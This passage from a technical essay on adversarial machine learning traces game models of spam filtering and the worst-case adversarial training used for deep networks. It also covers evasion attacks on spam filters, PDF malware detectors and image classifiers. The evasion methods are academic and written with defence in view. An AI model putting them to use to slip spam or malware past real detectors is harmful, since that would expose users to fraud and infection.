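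A little doubt about whether spammers choose the best disguise fixes one weakness of the 2004 filter. In the worked example, the filter delivered a spam whose sender had added four words when three were enough. Original messages with none of the four words are $19^4 = 130{,}321$ times as common among spam as the finished message. If the provider thinks there is one chance in 30,000 that a spammer would add all four, the finished message becomes about 5.3 times as likely under spam. Its score rises by 1.7, from 1.5 below the threshold to just above it, so the filter blocks it. The 2004 filter also delivered the original spam if the sender left it undisguised. To block that message, the provider has to believe that more than about 8% of such spammers don't use a disguise.

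The spammer's guess at its chance of being blocked is the hardest part to model. It depends on what the spammer thinks the provider believes about spammers, which depends on what the provider thinks the spammer believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues cut this regress short by taking the provider's own estimate of the probability that a message is spam, allowing for tampering, and adding an adjustable amount of uncertainty around it.

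*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) takes its test mail from Spambase, a public collection that includes 1,813 spam emails and records which of 54 words appear in each email. The simulated spammer could add one word, which reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes from 88.6% to 76.1% and raised the share of spam it missed from 19% to 50%. The filter based on adversarial risk analysis was more than 90% accurate under attack, better than naive Bayes on untouched mail. It did worse as uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs increased.

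The provider's uncertainty about payoffs was small in this comparison. The spammer gained 5 from a delivered message, and the provider's estimate of that gain had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A word reduced the spammer's payoff by 0.5, and the provider assumed a reduction between 0.4 and 0.6. The result shows that the filter works when the provider's guesses are centred on the truth, which Brückner and colleagues had found difficult to achieve.

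Computation also limits the method, because the provider has to simulate the spammer's choice for every possible original of a message. A message containing 20 of the 54 words has 21 possible originals if the spammer adds at most one word, 211 if at most two, and 6,196 if at most four.

### Choosing a filter at random

The Nash prediction games have equilibria in which the provider uses one filter, because both players' cost functions are convex. But a fixed filter gives attackers an unchanging target and is hard to keep secret. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a provider can efficiently learn a type of filter, an attacker can efficiently copy it. The attacker collects messages, records the filter's decisions and trains the same type of filter on them. Because that type includes the provider's filter, the attacker can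 make the copy as accurate as it likes with enough examples. Lowd and Meek had shown something similar, but only for linear filters.

Suppose the provider instead has two filters that disagree on a share $\Delta$ of mail, and picks one at random for each message, using filter 1 with probability $p$. An attacker who fits a single copy to the resulting decisions then gets at least a share $\Delta \min(p, 1-p)$ of them wrong.

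The best $p$ depends on the kind of attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts one message that is certain to pass one filter and passes the other with probability $1-\Delta$. An attack on filter 1 succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)\Delta$, and an attack on filter 2 with probability $1-p\Delta$. The provider minimizes the larger of these probabilities by setting $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever the accuracy of the two filters, and the attack then succeeds with probability $1 - \Delta/2$.

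That gives little protection if both filters are accurate. Filters with error rates of 2% and 3% disagree on at most 5% of mail, so the attack succeeds at least 97.5% of the time. Less accurate filters could disagree more and would then do better against this attack, but Vorobeychik and Li take this as a sign that considering only targeted attacks is unwise.

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker can't choose individual messages and spoils the filter's decisions on some share of all mail. The provider's choice of filter then matters mainly for the rest of the mail, where the more accurate filter is better. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that the provider should usually run that filter alone. The main exception is when randomizing between filters would steer the attacker towards one that is much harder to attack. They consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack and spear phishing, which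 is aimed at particular people, closer to a targeted one.

They also tried copying filters trained on email from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Choosing at random between two filters, each using a different half of the features, made copying harder when the provider had little training data. The advantage faded with more data, probably because the two filters' predictions became more alike.

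The attacker in this model can change a message without penalty. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, where the defender has to randomize, the attacker faces a trade-off between gain and detection. An attacker who uses behaviour pattern $v$ earns a reward $R(v)$ but loses $c_d$ if detected. The defender gains $c_d$ from detection and loses $c_{fa}$ for each false alarm.

Suppose one app in five in an app store is malicious. A malicious app can earn 1, 2 or 3 before the store removes it, depending on how aggressively it behaves, and a ban costs its owner 4. Flagging an honest app costs the store 2. The table shows the equilibrium.

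| Reward from this behaviour | Honest apps that behave this way | Malicious apps that behave this way | Chance that the store flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The attacker's expected payoff is 1 in every row, so it has no reason to prefer one behaviour to another. In the last two rows, the store's expected gain from catching malicious apps equals its expected loss from flagging honest ones, so the store is indifferent too. The store can produce these probabilities by choosing at random among three simple rules. A quarter of the time it flags every app with a reward of 2 or more, another quarter of the time it flags only apps with a reward of 3, and otherwise it flags nothing.

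If the store used a fixed rule instead, the two sides would keep reacting to each other, as in the repeated version of the 2004 game.

For any behaviour that the defender detects with a probability between 0 and 1, a formula gives the attacker's imitation of normal users:

$$\alpha_v = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\cdot P_N(v)$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the probability that an attacker behaves as $v$ describes, $P_N(v)$ is the same probability for a normal user, and $p$ is the share of attackers. In the example, the coefficient of $P_N(v)$ is 2. With $N$ possible patterns, the defender has to consider only $N+1$ threshold rules, compared with $2^N$ classifiers.

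Dritsoula and colleagues point out that their model doesn't fit spam filtering. It assumes that an attacker keeps its reward after detection, which is reasonable for fake news or malicious apps, but a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message. Whether an email provider should randomize therefore remains open.

### Whole words instead of fractions

The reduction of the Stackelberg game in 2011 to one equation per message required an adversary who could change words by fractions. Li and Vorobeychik work directly with yes-or-no features. They treat each spam in the training mail as what its sender would ideally like to send, and write $O(w, x_i)$ for the version the sender would choose after seeing the filter $w$. The provider minimizes

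$$\sum_{\text{legitimate}} \ell(f(x_i), -1) \;+\; \sum_{\text{spam}} \ell\big(f(O(w, x_i)), +1\big) \;+\; \delta \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $f$ is the filter's score. The last term penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The provider thus decides which words to ignore at the same time as it plans for evasion. Doing the two separately can backfire, because a filter that uses few words gives the spammer fewer words to change.

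Li and Vorobeychik solve the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program needs constraints that make $O(w, x_i)$ at least as good for the spammer as every other version of the message. There are too many versions to list, so they use constraint generation, which starts with a few versions, finds the best filter and then works out the spammer's reply to it. If that reply is not among the versions already included, the method adds a constraint for it and solves the program again.

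They also define a transformation cost that allows for substitution. Most earlier models count replacing a word as two changes, a removal and an addition. Under the new cost, features can be equivalent to the spammer, as synonyms are, and swapping one for another needn't move the message further from the spammer's ideal. A filter gains little from a high weight on "cheap" if the spammer can write "inexpensive" instead.

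The exact method becomes slow on large problems, so Li and Vorobeychik also propose retraining. The provider trains a filter, computes each spammer's reply, adds the replies to the training mail as spam and trains again, until no new replies appear. This works with any learning algorithm and almost any model of the adversary. If the process stops, the training mail includes every spammer's reply to the final filter, so retraining minimizes an upper bound on the provider's loss under attack. In tests on spam and handwritten digits, the exact method beat several earlier defences, and retraining did nearly as well while handling much larger problems.

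The bound can be loose, as in the earlier game with a single word. The spammer there deleted the word if its weight was above 0.832, and a provider that ignored the spammer chose 1.63. Retraining adds a copy of the message without the word, but that copy has a score of zero whatever the weight, so the provider chooses 1.63 again and the process stops. A weight just below 0.832 would keep the word in the message and cut the loss from 0.83 to about 0.40. Retraining misses this weight because it fits the filter to the spammer's past changes without accounting for how a different filter would affect what the spammer does.

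### More than one kind of spammer

Li and Vorobeychik's spammers want to send different messages but respond to the filter by the same rule. In practice, one spammer may find rewriting much easier than another. Suppose the word game has two kinds of spammer, and the penalty for deleting the word is 0.5 for the first, as before, and 2 for the second. The second kind keeps the word until the word's weight reaches about 2.6. If the provider faced only the second kind, its best weight would be 1.63.

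If the two kinds of spammer send equal amounts of spam, a provider that planned for a single spammer with the average cost would also choose a weight of 1.63. Half the spammers would then delete the word, and the provider's cost would be 0.57. A weight just below 0.832 keeps the word in all the spam and lowers the provider's cost to 0.40. The lower weight is better as long as the spammers with the lower rewriting cost send more than about one-sixth of the spam.

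Zhou and Kantarcioglu's nested Stackelberg games, published in 2016, handle several types of adversary by placing games against individual types inside a larger game. Few of the other models extend easily to several types. Dritsoula and colleagues note that the step that reduces their game to a simple matrix would fail with two or more types of strategic attacker.

### Why squared loss makes the game solvable

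The 2011 Stackelberg game is generally not convex, so Brückner and Scheffer's method can stop at a filter that isn't the best one. But if both players have squared losses, the provider can always find the best filter.

In this version each message $x_i$ has a true label $y_i$, which the provider wants the filter to predict, and a label $z_i$, which the adversary wants it to predict. The adversary chooses $x'_i$ to minimize

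$$(w \cdot x'_i - z_i)^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the cost of rewriting. As in Brückner and Scheffer's Theorem 1, the adversary moves the message only along $w$. To change the score from $s_0 = w \cdot x_i$ to $s$, it pays $\gamma (s - s_0)^2 / \lVert w \rVert^2$. With $\alpha = \lVert w \rVert^2/\gamma$, its best score is

$$s = \frac{s_0 + \alpha z_i}{1 + \alpha}$$

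The new score is a weighted average of the original score and the one the adversary wants. Large filter weights or a small penalty for rewriting make $\alpha$ large, which brings the score closer to the adversary's target. With logistic loss, the adversary's reply had no explicit formula and was instead defined as the solution of an equation.

The provider can insert this formula into its own squared loss, which gives a ratio of two quadratic expressions in $w$ and $\alpha$ with the single constraint $\lVert w \rVert^2 = \gamma\alpha$. The S-lemma applies to problems with one quadratic constraint. It lets the provider prove that no filter has a loss below some number $\mu$ by finding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that makes a certain quadratic expression nonnegative everywhere. The conditions on $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are convex, even though the original problem isn't.

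Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding used this in 2020. They guess the lowest achievable loss, check whether any filter beats the guess, and halve the range of possible values each time. Each check is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that requires a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, and the method typically needs about 30 of them. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) makes the guess a variable, so a single semidefinite program is enough. A change of coordinates then turns the large matrix condition into many small ones, which a solver can handle far faster.

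The 2022 reformulation removes the fraction altogether. It replaces $w$ and $\alpha$ with

$$\tilde w = \frac{2w}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + 1}$$

Substituting $\lVert w \rVert^2 = \gamma\alpha$ gives $\lVert \tilde w \rVert^2 + \tilde\alpha^2 = 1$, so every filter corresponds to a point on a sphere. In the new variables, the rewritten score is

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{2}\,\tilde w \cdot x_i + \frac{1 + \tilde\alpha}{2}\,z_i$$

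This is linear in $\tilde w$ and $\tilde\alpha$, so the provider solves an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere.

With a single spam message, this can be solved by hand. Let $x = 1$, $y = 1$, $z = -1$ and $\gamma = 1$. The score is $s = (\tilde w - \tilde\alpha - 1)/2$, and the provider wants it as close to 1 as possible. The point $(\tilde w, \tilde\alpha)$ lies on a circle of radius 1, where $\tilde w - \tilde\alpha$ is largest at $\tilde w = 1/\sqrt2$ and $\tilde\alpha = -1/\sqrt2$. This gives a score of about 0.21 and, after converting back, a filter weight of $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$. A provider that ignored the spammer would choose a weight of 1, and the spammer would push the score down to 0.

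### Faster solvers

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) gives a simpler way to solve the problem on the sphere. The algorithm keeps two copies of the solution. In each round it improves one copy while ignoring the sphere constraint, moves the other to the nearest point on the sphere, and records the difference between them, which it uses to pull them together in the next round. The step that takes the most computation uses the same matrix every round, so the algorithm factorizes the matrix once and reuses the result.

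The table gives running times in seconds on artificial data. The first row comes from the 2021 paper and the others from Wei and colleagues, who used a different computer.

| Data | Examples | Features | Bisection (2020) | Cone program (2021) | Sphere, earlier solver | Sphere, 2026 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000 | 2,000 | 7,496 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Dense | 5,000 | 10,000 | – | 27.2 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
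| Sparse | 15,000 | 30,000 | – | 342 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| Sparse | 90,000 | 30,000 | – | 490 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

The 2021 paper reports a speed-up of more than 20,000 times for the case in the first row, but that leaves out 0.41 seconds for a matrix decomposition that the method needs. With that time included, the speed-up is nearly 10,000 times. The 2026 algorithm is about 500 times as fast as the cone program in its best case, but only about twice as fast on dense data. It is faster than the earlier solver for the sphere in only one of the three cases shown. The sparse examples average only three nonzero features out of 30,000, far fewer than the number of different words in most emails.

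Wei and colleagues say that their algorithm always reaches the best filter, but their argument seems to have a gap. They prove that it approaches points satisfying the first-order conditions, then infer that such points are globally optimal. In the one-message example, the worst point on the circle, directly opposite the solution, also satisfies those conditions. In their tests on real data, though, the algorithm's objective value never differed from the cone program's by more than about 0.01%.

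The 2021 and 2026 papers take all their real data from outside spam filtering. One task predicts the quality scores of 1,599 red wines from 11 chemical measurements, while a simulated producer alters the measurements to raise the predicted score to at least 6 or 8. Other tasks predict the number of comments on blog posts or use data on residential buildings and insurance.

Squared loss suits these regression tasks, but it is a poor fit for a filter that aims for a score of 1 on spam and −1 on legitimate mail, because it penalizes a spam message with a score of 3 as heavily as one with a score of −1. The formulation also drops the penalty on large filter weights that the 2011 game included. The speed gains since 2020 therefore don't remove the obstacle that Brückner and Scheffer faced with large mail collections, unless a provider accepts a less suitable loss.

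### When rewording costs almost nothing

All of these models depend on the spammer's cost of changing a message. A language model makes one part of that cost much smaller, because it can reword a whole message with little effort from the sender. The game models give some idea of the consequences, but their results are calculations, not measurements of deployed filters.

In the one-message game with squared loss, the highest score the provider can obtain on the rewritten spam is $(\sqrt{1+\gamma}-1)/2$, where a larger $\gamma$ penalizes rewriting more heavily. At $\gamma = 8$ the provider can reach its target of 1. At $\gamma = 1$ it gets 0.21, and at $\gamma = 0.1$ only 0.02, barely on the spam side of zero. No choice of weight can do better, because a larger weight makes the spammer change the message more.

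This calculation lowers the cost of changing every feature, which overstates the effect of a language model. Rewording doesn't change the sending server or the address a link leads to, and the message still has to sell something. A provider could instead give each feature its own cost and lower only the cost of changing words. The filter would then rely more on the other features, which is what Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had concluded about features that lose their value after spammers adapt.

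The 2004 filter misses disguises that contain unnecessary changes, and a spammer has no reason to avoid such changes if they take no effort. Li and Vorobeychik's substitution cost fits machine rewording better because it lets the spammer exchange equivalent words. In adversarial risk analysis, the provider could allow for much lower costs when it simulates the spammer.

If messages became cheaper, spammers might also send more of them. The prediction games hold the share of spam fixed, but Rios Insua and colleagues point out that an attacker can change that share as well as alter the messages. If spam rose from half of all mail to 90%, the prior odds of spam would increase ninefold, and the score of every message, including legitimate ones, would rise by 2.2.

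## 2013 to 2019: deep learning adopts a worst-case game

While some researchers refined game models in which spammers had their own payoffs, others found that deep neural networks mislabel images after changes too small for a person to notice. These networks pass an image through many layers of simple units and learn the weights of the connections between units from labelled examples. From 2017 a standard defence was to train the network against an attacker that aims only to raise the network's loss and faces no penalty for changing an image.

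### Small changes that fool a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$ that a network $f$ classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that produced it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The problem has the same form as the minimum cost camouflage of 2004, except that the cost is distance and the goal is the wrong label instead of delivery. In the 2004 model, the spammer then checks whether the disguise is worth its cost. Szegedy and colleagues included no such check because they were studying a weakness of the network, not an attacker's profit.

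They found a successful change for every image they tried. On AlexNet, a well-known network for photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than 1% of a pixel's range, and the network labelled the altered photographs shown in the paper as ostriches. For one small network that read handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.058 made it misclassify every training image, while random noise five times as strong caused errors on only 5% of them. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different data.

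Biggio came to the problem from spam and malware. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, the online version of a 2013 conference paper, cite both the 2004 filter and the prediction games, but thought real attackers' constraints too complex for the existing game models. Their attacker starts from a malicious file $x^0$ and makes it look as harmless as possible within a limit:

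$$\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $g$ is the classifier's score, which is high for malicious files. An attacker who stopped just past the threshold would fail if the defender adjusted it slightly, so the attacker in this model lowers the score as far as the distance limit allows. The distance $d$ should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a spammer who can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning.

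They tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files that count keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content can corrupt a PDF. With each detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords nearly always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. An attacker who didn't know the detector but trained a copy on 100 files did almost as well. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, but mainly because their scores were flat in places, which gave the search no direction to follow. The attack worked far better on them once it also favoured files that resembled known harmless ones.

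*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) notes that later work used the same optimization problem to attack deep networks with altered images.

### Training against the worst permitted change

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed altered images into the training data, mostly to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Their search was too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

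$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

$L$ is the network's loss, $w$ now stands for all its weights, and $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the effects add up. In a linear classifier with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed.

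For a linear filter the step is exactly the worst change within the limit. With logistic loss, training on a spam message then means minimizing

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - w \cdot x}\right)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is the box model that El Ghaoui and colleagues had worked out for linear classifiers in 2003, with every feature free to move by $\varepsilon$. For a deep network the step is only an approximation, though a useful one. Training on a mixture of original and altered digits cut one network's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%.

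Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the general problem:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(w, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on one image with a change $\delta$ from the perturbation set $S$, and the learner chooses the weights that minimize this loss on average. Earlier researchers had posed the same problem for linear filters, where the inner maximum often has a formula, but in a deep network the attacker has to search for it.

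Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. The search starts at a random point in the set, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the set, and repeats. For each batch, adversarial training attacks every image this way and then updates the weights on the altered images. With seven attack steps per image, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

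Projected gradient descent kept ending at nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starting points around a single image. This was not guaranteed, because a network's loss has many separate peaks and the search could have stopped at a low one, giving a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues took the result as evidence that a network trained to withstand projected gradient descent would withstand any other attack that relies on the loss gradient.

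In their 2017 experiments, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range for digits, and by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Images | Training | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, strongest attack listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Adversarial | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step attack | 90.3% | 0.0% |
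| CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The network in the third row classified 95.1% of images correctly when the attacker used the one-step method it had trained against, and none when the attacker took more steps. It had learned to resist only that attack, much as the 2004 filter catches a spammer who adds three words and misses one who adds four. The min-max problem is meant to prevent this, since a low worst-case loss rules out every attack in the set, whatever method the attacker uses. But that guarantee requires the true maximum loss, and the search finds only a lower bound on it.

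### From the spam game to the worst-case game

Three steps turn the Stackelberg prediction game into this problem. For a single message, the spam game is

$$\min_w\; \ell_L(w, x'(w)), \qquad x'(w) \in \arg\min_{x'}\big[\ell_A(w, x') + W(x, x')\big]$$

where $\ell_L$ and $\ell_A$ are the losses of learner and adversary and $W$ is the transformation cost.

1. The order of moves stays the same. The learner commits to its weights, and the attacker sees them and replies.
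2. The attacker's loss becomes the exact opposite of the learner's, $\ell_A = -\ell_L$.
3. The transformation cost becomes zero for every $x'$ in the perturbation set and infinite for every other.

The adversary's problem is then to maximize $\ell_L(w, x')$ over the set, and putting its reply into the learner's problem gives

$$\min_w\; \max_{x' \in S}\; \ell_L(w, x')$$

Brückner and Scheffer had reached this form in 2011, as the worst-case instance of their game. The cost in the third step also resembles the one in the 2004 equilibrium theorem, where a change cost either one unit or infinity. In that theorem, however, a spammer facing a cost of one unit could still decide that delivery wasn't worth it.

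Biggio and colleagues used distance to measure the attacker's effort, whereas Mądry and colleagues chose the set of allowed changes to capture which images look alike to a person, so that the original label remains correct. An attacker may be able to make far larger changes, or have no reason to make even small ones.

The set also applies to every class. Taken literally, the formula assumes that honest senders rewrite their mail so that the filter blocks it. A provider can avoid this by limiting the set for each legitimate message to the message itself. The 2004 model likewise assumes that legitimate mail stays unchanged.

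The tie rule that mattered in the Stackelberg prediction game no longer matters, because all of the attacker's best replies cause the learner the same loss.

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, proved that the game has an equilibrium when the network's structure is fixed and its weights are bounded, and that the learner's part of it is the solution of adversarial training. They also compared the orders of move. Suppose the learner can choose between two networks and the attacker between two attacks, with these losses for the learner (their example with $a = 0.5$, and 1 added to every entry):

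| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Network B** | 0 | 1 |

If the learner commits first, the attacker can cause a loss of 1 against either network. If they move at the same time and may randomize, the learner's expected loss is 2/3. If the attacker commits first, it chooses attack 2, and the learner responds with network A, for a loss of 0.5. Gao and colleagues show that the learner's loss always falls in this order or stays the same, so moving first never helps the learner here. In the game with two spam filters, committing first helped the provider because the lenient filter led the spammer to send plain spam. An attacker whose interests are exactly opposed to the learner's always picks the most damaging reply, so the learner can't induce a milder one.

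### Why the learner can ignore the attacker's reaction

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. When the weights change, the attacker's best reply changes too. For a model with one weight $w$ and one feature, the slope of the learner's loss has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,L(w, x'(w)) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{dx'}{dw}$$

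The first part treats the altered input as fixed. The second accounts for the attacker's reaction.

In the worst-case game the second part is zero. If the attacker's best point lies inside the set, the loss is at a peak there, so $\partial L/\partial x' = 0$. If the best point is at the end of the permitted interval, a small change in $w$ normally leaves it there, so $dx'/dw = 0$. Danskin's theorem gives the general result. If $S$ is closed and bounded, the loss has a continuous gradient in the weights, and the attacker has a single best point $\delta^*$, then

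$$\nabla_w \max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_w L(w, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The learner can find the attacker's best point, treat it as an ordinary training example and update the weights as usual.

A spammer who bears costs changes this. Take a spam message with $x = 1$ and let the learner's loss be $(wx' - 1)^2$. In the worst-case game, the attacker may choose any $x'$ between 0.8 and 1.2. In the general-sum game, the spammer wants a score of −1 and pays $(x'-1)^2$ for the change. This is the squared-loss game of Wei and colleagues with one feature and $\gamma = 1$, and the spammer's reply is

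$$x'(w) = \frac{1 - w}{1 + w^2}, \qquad \frac{dx'}{dw} = \frac{w^2 - 2w - 1}{(1+w^2)^2}$$

The table shows the slopes at $w = 0.5$.

| | Attacker's reply | Slope with the reply fixed | Reaction | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | 0.8 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |
| General-sum game | 0.4 | −0.64 | +0.90 | +0.26 |

In the worst-case game, the learner should raise the weight, and the slope calculated with the reply held fixed is exactly right. In the general-sum game, the slope calculated this way has the wrong sign, so a learner following it would raise the weight when the spammer's reaction means it should lower it. If the learner kept ignoring the reaction, it would end at $w = 1$, where the spammer reduces the feature to zero and the loss is 1. The best weight is 0.41, with a loss of 0.63.

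The shortcut needs both changes to the spam game. Even if the attacker's goal is the exact opposite of the learner's, a graded cost makes the attacker stop where further damage is no longer worth the cost. The loss is still rising at that point, so $\partial L/\partial x'$ isn't zero and the attacker's reaction matters again.

Computing the attacker's reaction takes a lot of work when there are many features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so for each image the direct method solves a system of 3,072 equations built from the second derivatives of the attacker's objective. Other methods avoid writing out the system but still need extra passes through the network. Danskin's theorem makes all of this computation unnecessary.

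Its conditions don't quite hold for real networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that common types of network have kinks in their loss and that the search may find only a local peak. They argue that training almost never lands exactly on a kink, and their training loss did fall steadily. But they state a corollary that is too strong, namely that a step against the gradient at any best attack lowers the worst-case loss whenever that gradient isn't zero. In the worst-case game above, the replies 0.8 and 1.2 are equally damaging at $w = 1$. The slope at 0.8 is −0.32, so a step against it raises the weight, but the attacker would then switch to 1.2 and the loss would rise. This does little harm in the example, because $w = 1$ is the best weight and training with small steps would stay near it.

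Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) make a different objection in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. An attacker who maximizes the training loss can miss an actual error. The players care about the error rate, but it jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope, so adversarial training uses the cross-entropy instead, a smooth loss that grows as the network assigns less probability to the right class. With ten classes, for example, one altered image might get a probability of 0.11 for the right class, 0.09 for another and 0.10 for each of the rest. The network classifies it correctly, with a loss of 2.2. A second image might get 0.49 for the right class and 0.51 for a wrong one. The network misclassifies it, but the loss is only 0.7, so the attacker chooses the first image.

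Their remedy is to give the attacker its own objective, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, while the learner still minimizes cross-entropy. This makes the game general-sum, and Danskin's theorem doesn't apply because the attacker no longer maximizes the function that the learner minimizes. But the attacker's objective still includes no profit or cost. The two objectives differ only because each player needs a different smooth substitute for the same error rate.

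### What the translation leaves out

Unlike the 2004 spammer, the worst-case attacker does not weigh profit against costs. It makes any permitted change that raises the loss, even if the message stays blocked. The learner therefore prepares for attacks that a real spammer would have no reason to make.

The earlier game with one yes-or-no word shows what this can cost. The provider did best there with a weight just low enough that the spammer kept the word, at a cost of about 0.40. A provider that uses worst-case training has two possible perturbation sets:

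- If the set contains only the original message, the provider trains as if there were no spammer. The real spammer then deletes the word, and the provider's cost is 0.83.
- If the set also allows deletion, the modelled attacker deletes the word whenever its weight is positive. The word is then useless to the provider, which chooses a weight of zero and has a cost of 0.69.

Neither set leads to the best weight, because whether the real spammer deletes the word depends on the filter, and a fixed set can't represent that dependence.

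Unequal penalties for errors also disappeared, although the worst-case game allows them. Dalvi and colleagues penalized blocking a legitimate message far more than delivering a spam. Mądry and colleagues report plain accuracy, which counts every mistake the same. A provider could multiply the loss on each legitimate message by 100 and keep the game zero-sum, since the attacker's best change to each message would stay the same. The worst-case game fits less well when the attacker cares which mistake the classifier makes. A spammer gains when spam passes as legitimate mail but not when legitimate mail lands in the junk folder, whereas the worst-case attacker pursues both.

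## 2018 to 2026: why the earlier games were seldom reused

Adversarial training doesn't model the attacker's profits or costs, although the spam games had shown how to model both. Several explanations are plausible. The two literatures developed separately, researchers distrusted assumptions about attackers' motives, nobody knew what it costs an attacker to alter an image, the worst-case game was easier to train, and the theorems about spam filters don't carry over to deep networks. Researchers stated some of these reasons in print, and the others are inferences from their work.

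### Cited, but mostly as history

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, name the 2004 paper as the first work in the field that they know of. They cite the 2012 paper on Nash prediction games but not the 2011 paper on the Stackelberg version. They cover all of the game-theoretic defences in one paragraph and spend much of it questioning them.

Authors who cite the 2004 paper tend to leave out its cost model. Biggio and Roli say its filter retrains on simulated attacks, much like adversarial training. That description fits the paper's repeated game better than its main filter, which depends on the spammer's costs. Gao and colleagues call the paper seminal and say it models a simultaneous game, although Dalvi and colleagues mostly computed one reply by each side. In Gao and colleagues' own model, the attacker may change an image by up to a fixed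 amount at no cost.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed papers that propose defences against small changes to images and found that well over fifty followed the same rules. The attacker receives a random image, may change it by up to a fixed distance, and wins if the network then makes a mistake. These rules contain no term for what the attacker gains or spends.

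Rios Insua and colleagues, by contrast, describe game theory as the prevailing approach to adversarial machine learning. The two accounts are compatible, because adversarial training is a zero-sum game, while games in which the attacker has its own payoff became rare. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, say that most research combining game theory with adversarial machine learning relies on zero-sum games, though they give no count. Rios Insua and colleagues also had a reason to stress how common game theory was, since they were proposing an alternative.

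### Two literatures with different aims

Biggio and Roli argue that many papers on deep networks wrongly treat 2014 as the start of the field. A workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments met in 2007, and another series on security and artificial intelligence held its tenth meeting in 2017. They say that deep-learning researchers independently rediscovered several known techniques, such as attacking a copy of a classifier when the attacker cannot access the original.

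The two groups also began with different questions. Biggio and his co-workers wanted to know how criminals could evade spam and malware detectors. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what a network had learned. They expected that only visible changes to the object or its background would fool it, and were surprised that almost invisible ones did. Their experiment involved no criminal whose profits and costs they could model.

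Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history, since some of the rediscovered work was their own. Gilmer and colleagues agree that the defence papers developed without close connections to earlier security research, but they cite Biggio and Roli as their source, so theirs isn't an independent finding. Their agreement still carries some weight because Gilmer's co-authors included Ian Goodfellow, whose work with Szegedy had helped to start the newer literature.

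Separation can explain why many authors overlooked the spam games before 2018. It is a less convincing explanation for the years after these two surveys appeared. It also doesn't explain Biggio's choice, because he knew about the games in 2013 and still preferred an attacker with a fixed limit.

### Doubts about motives

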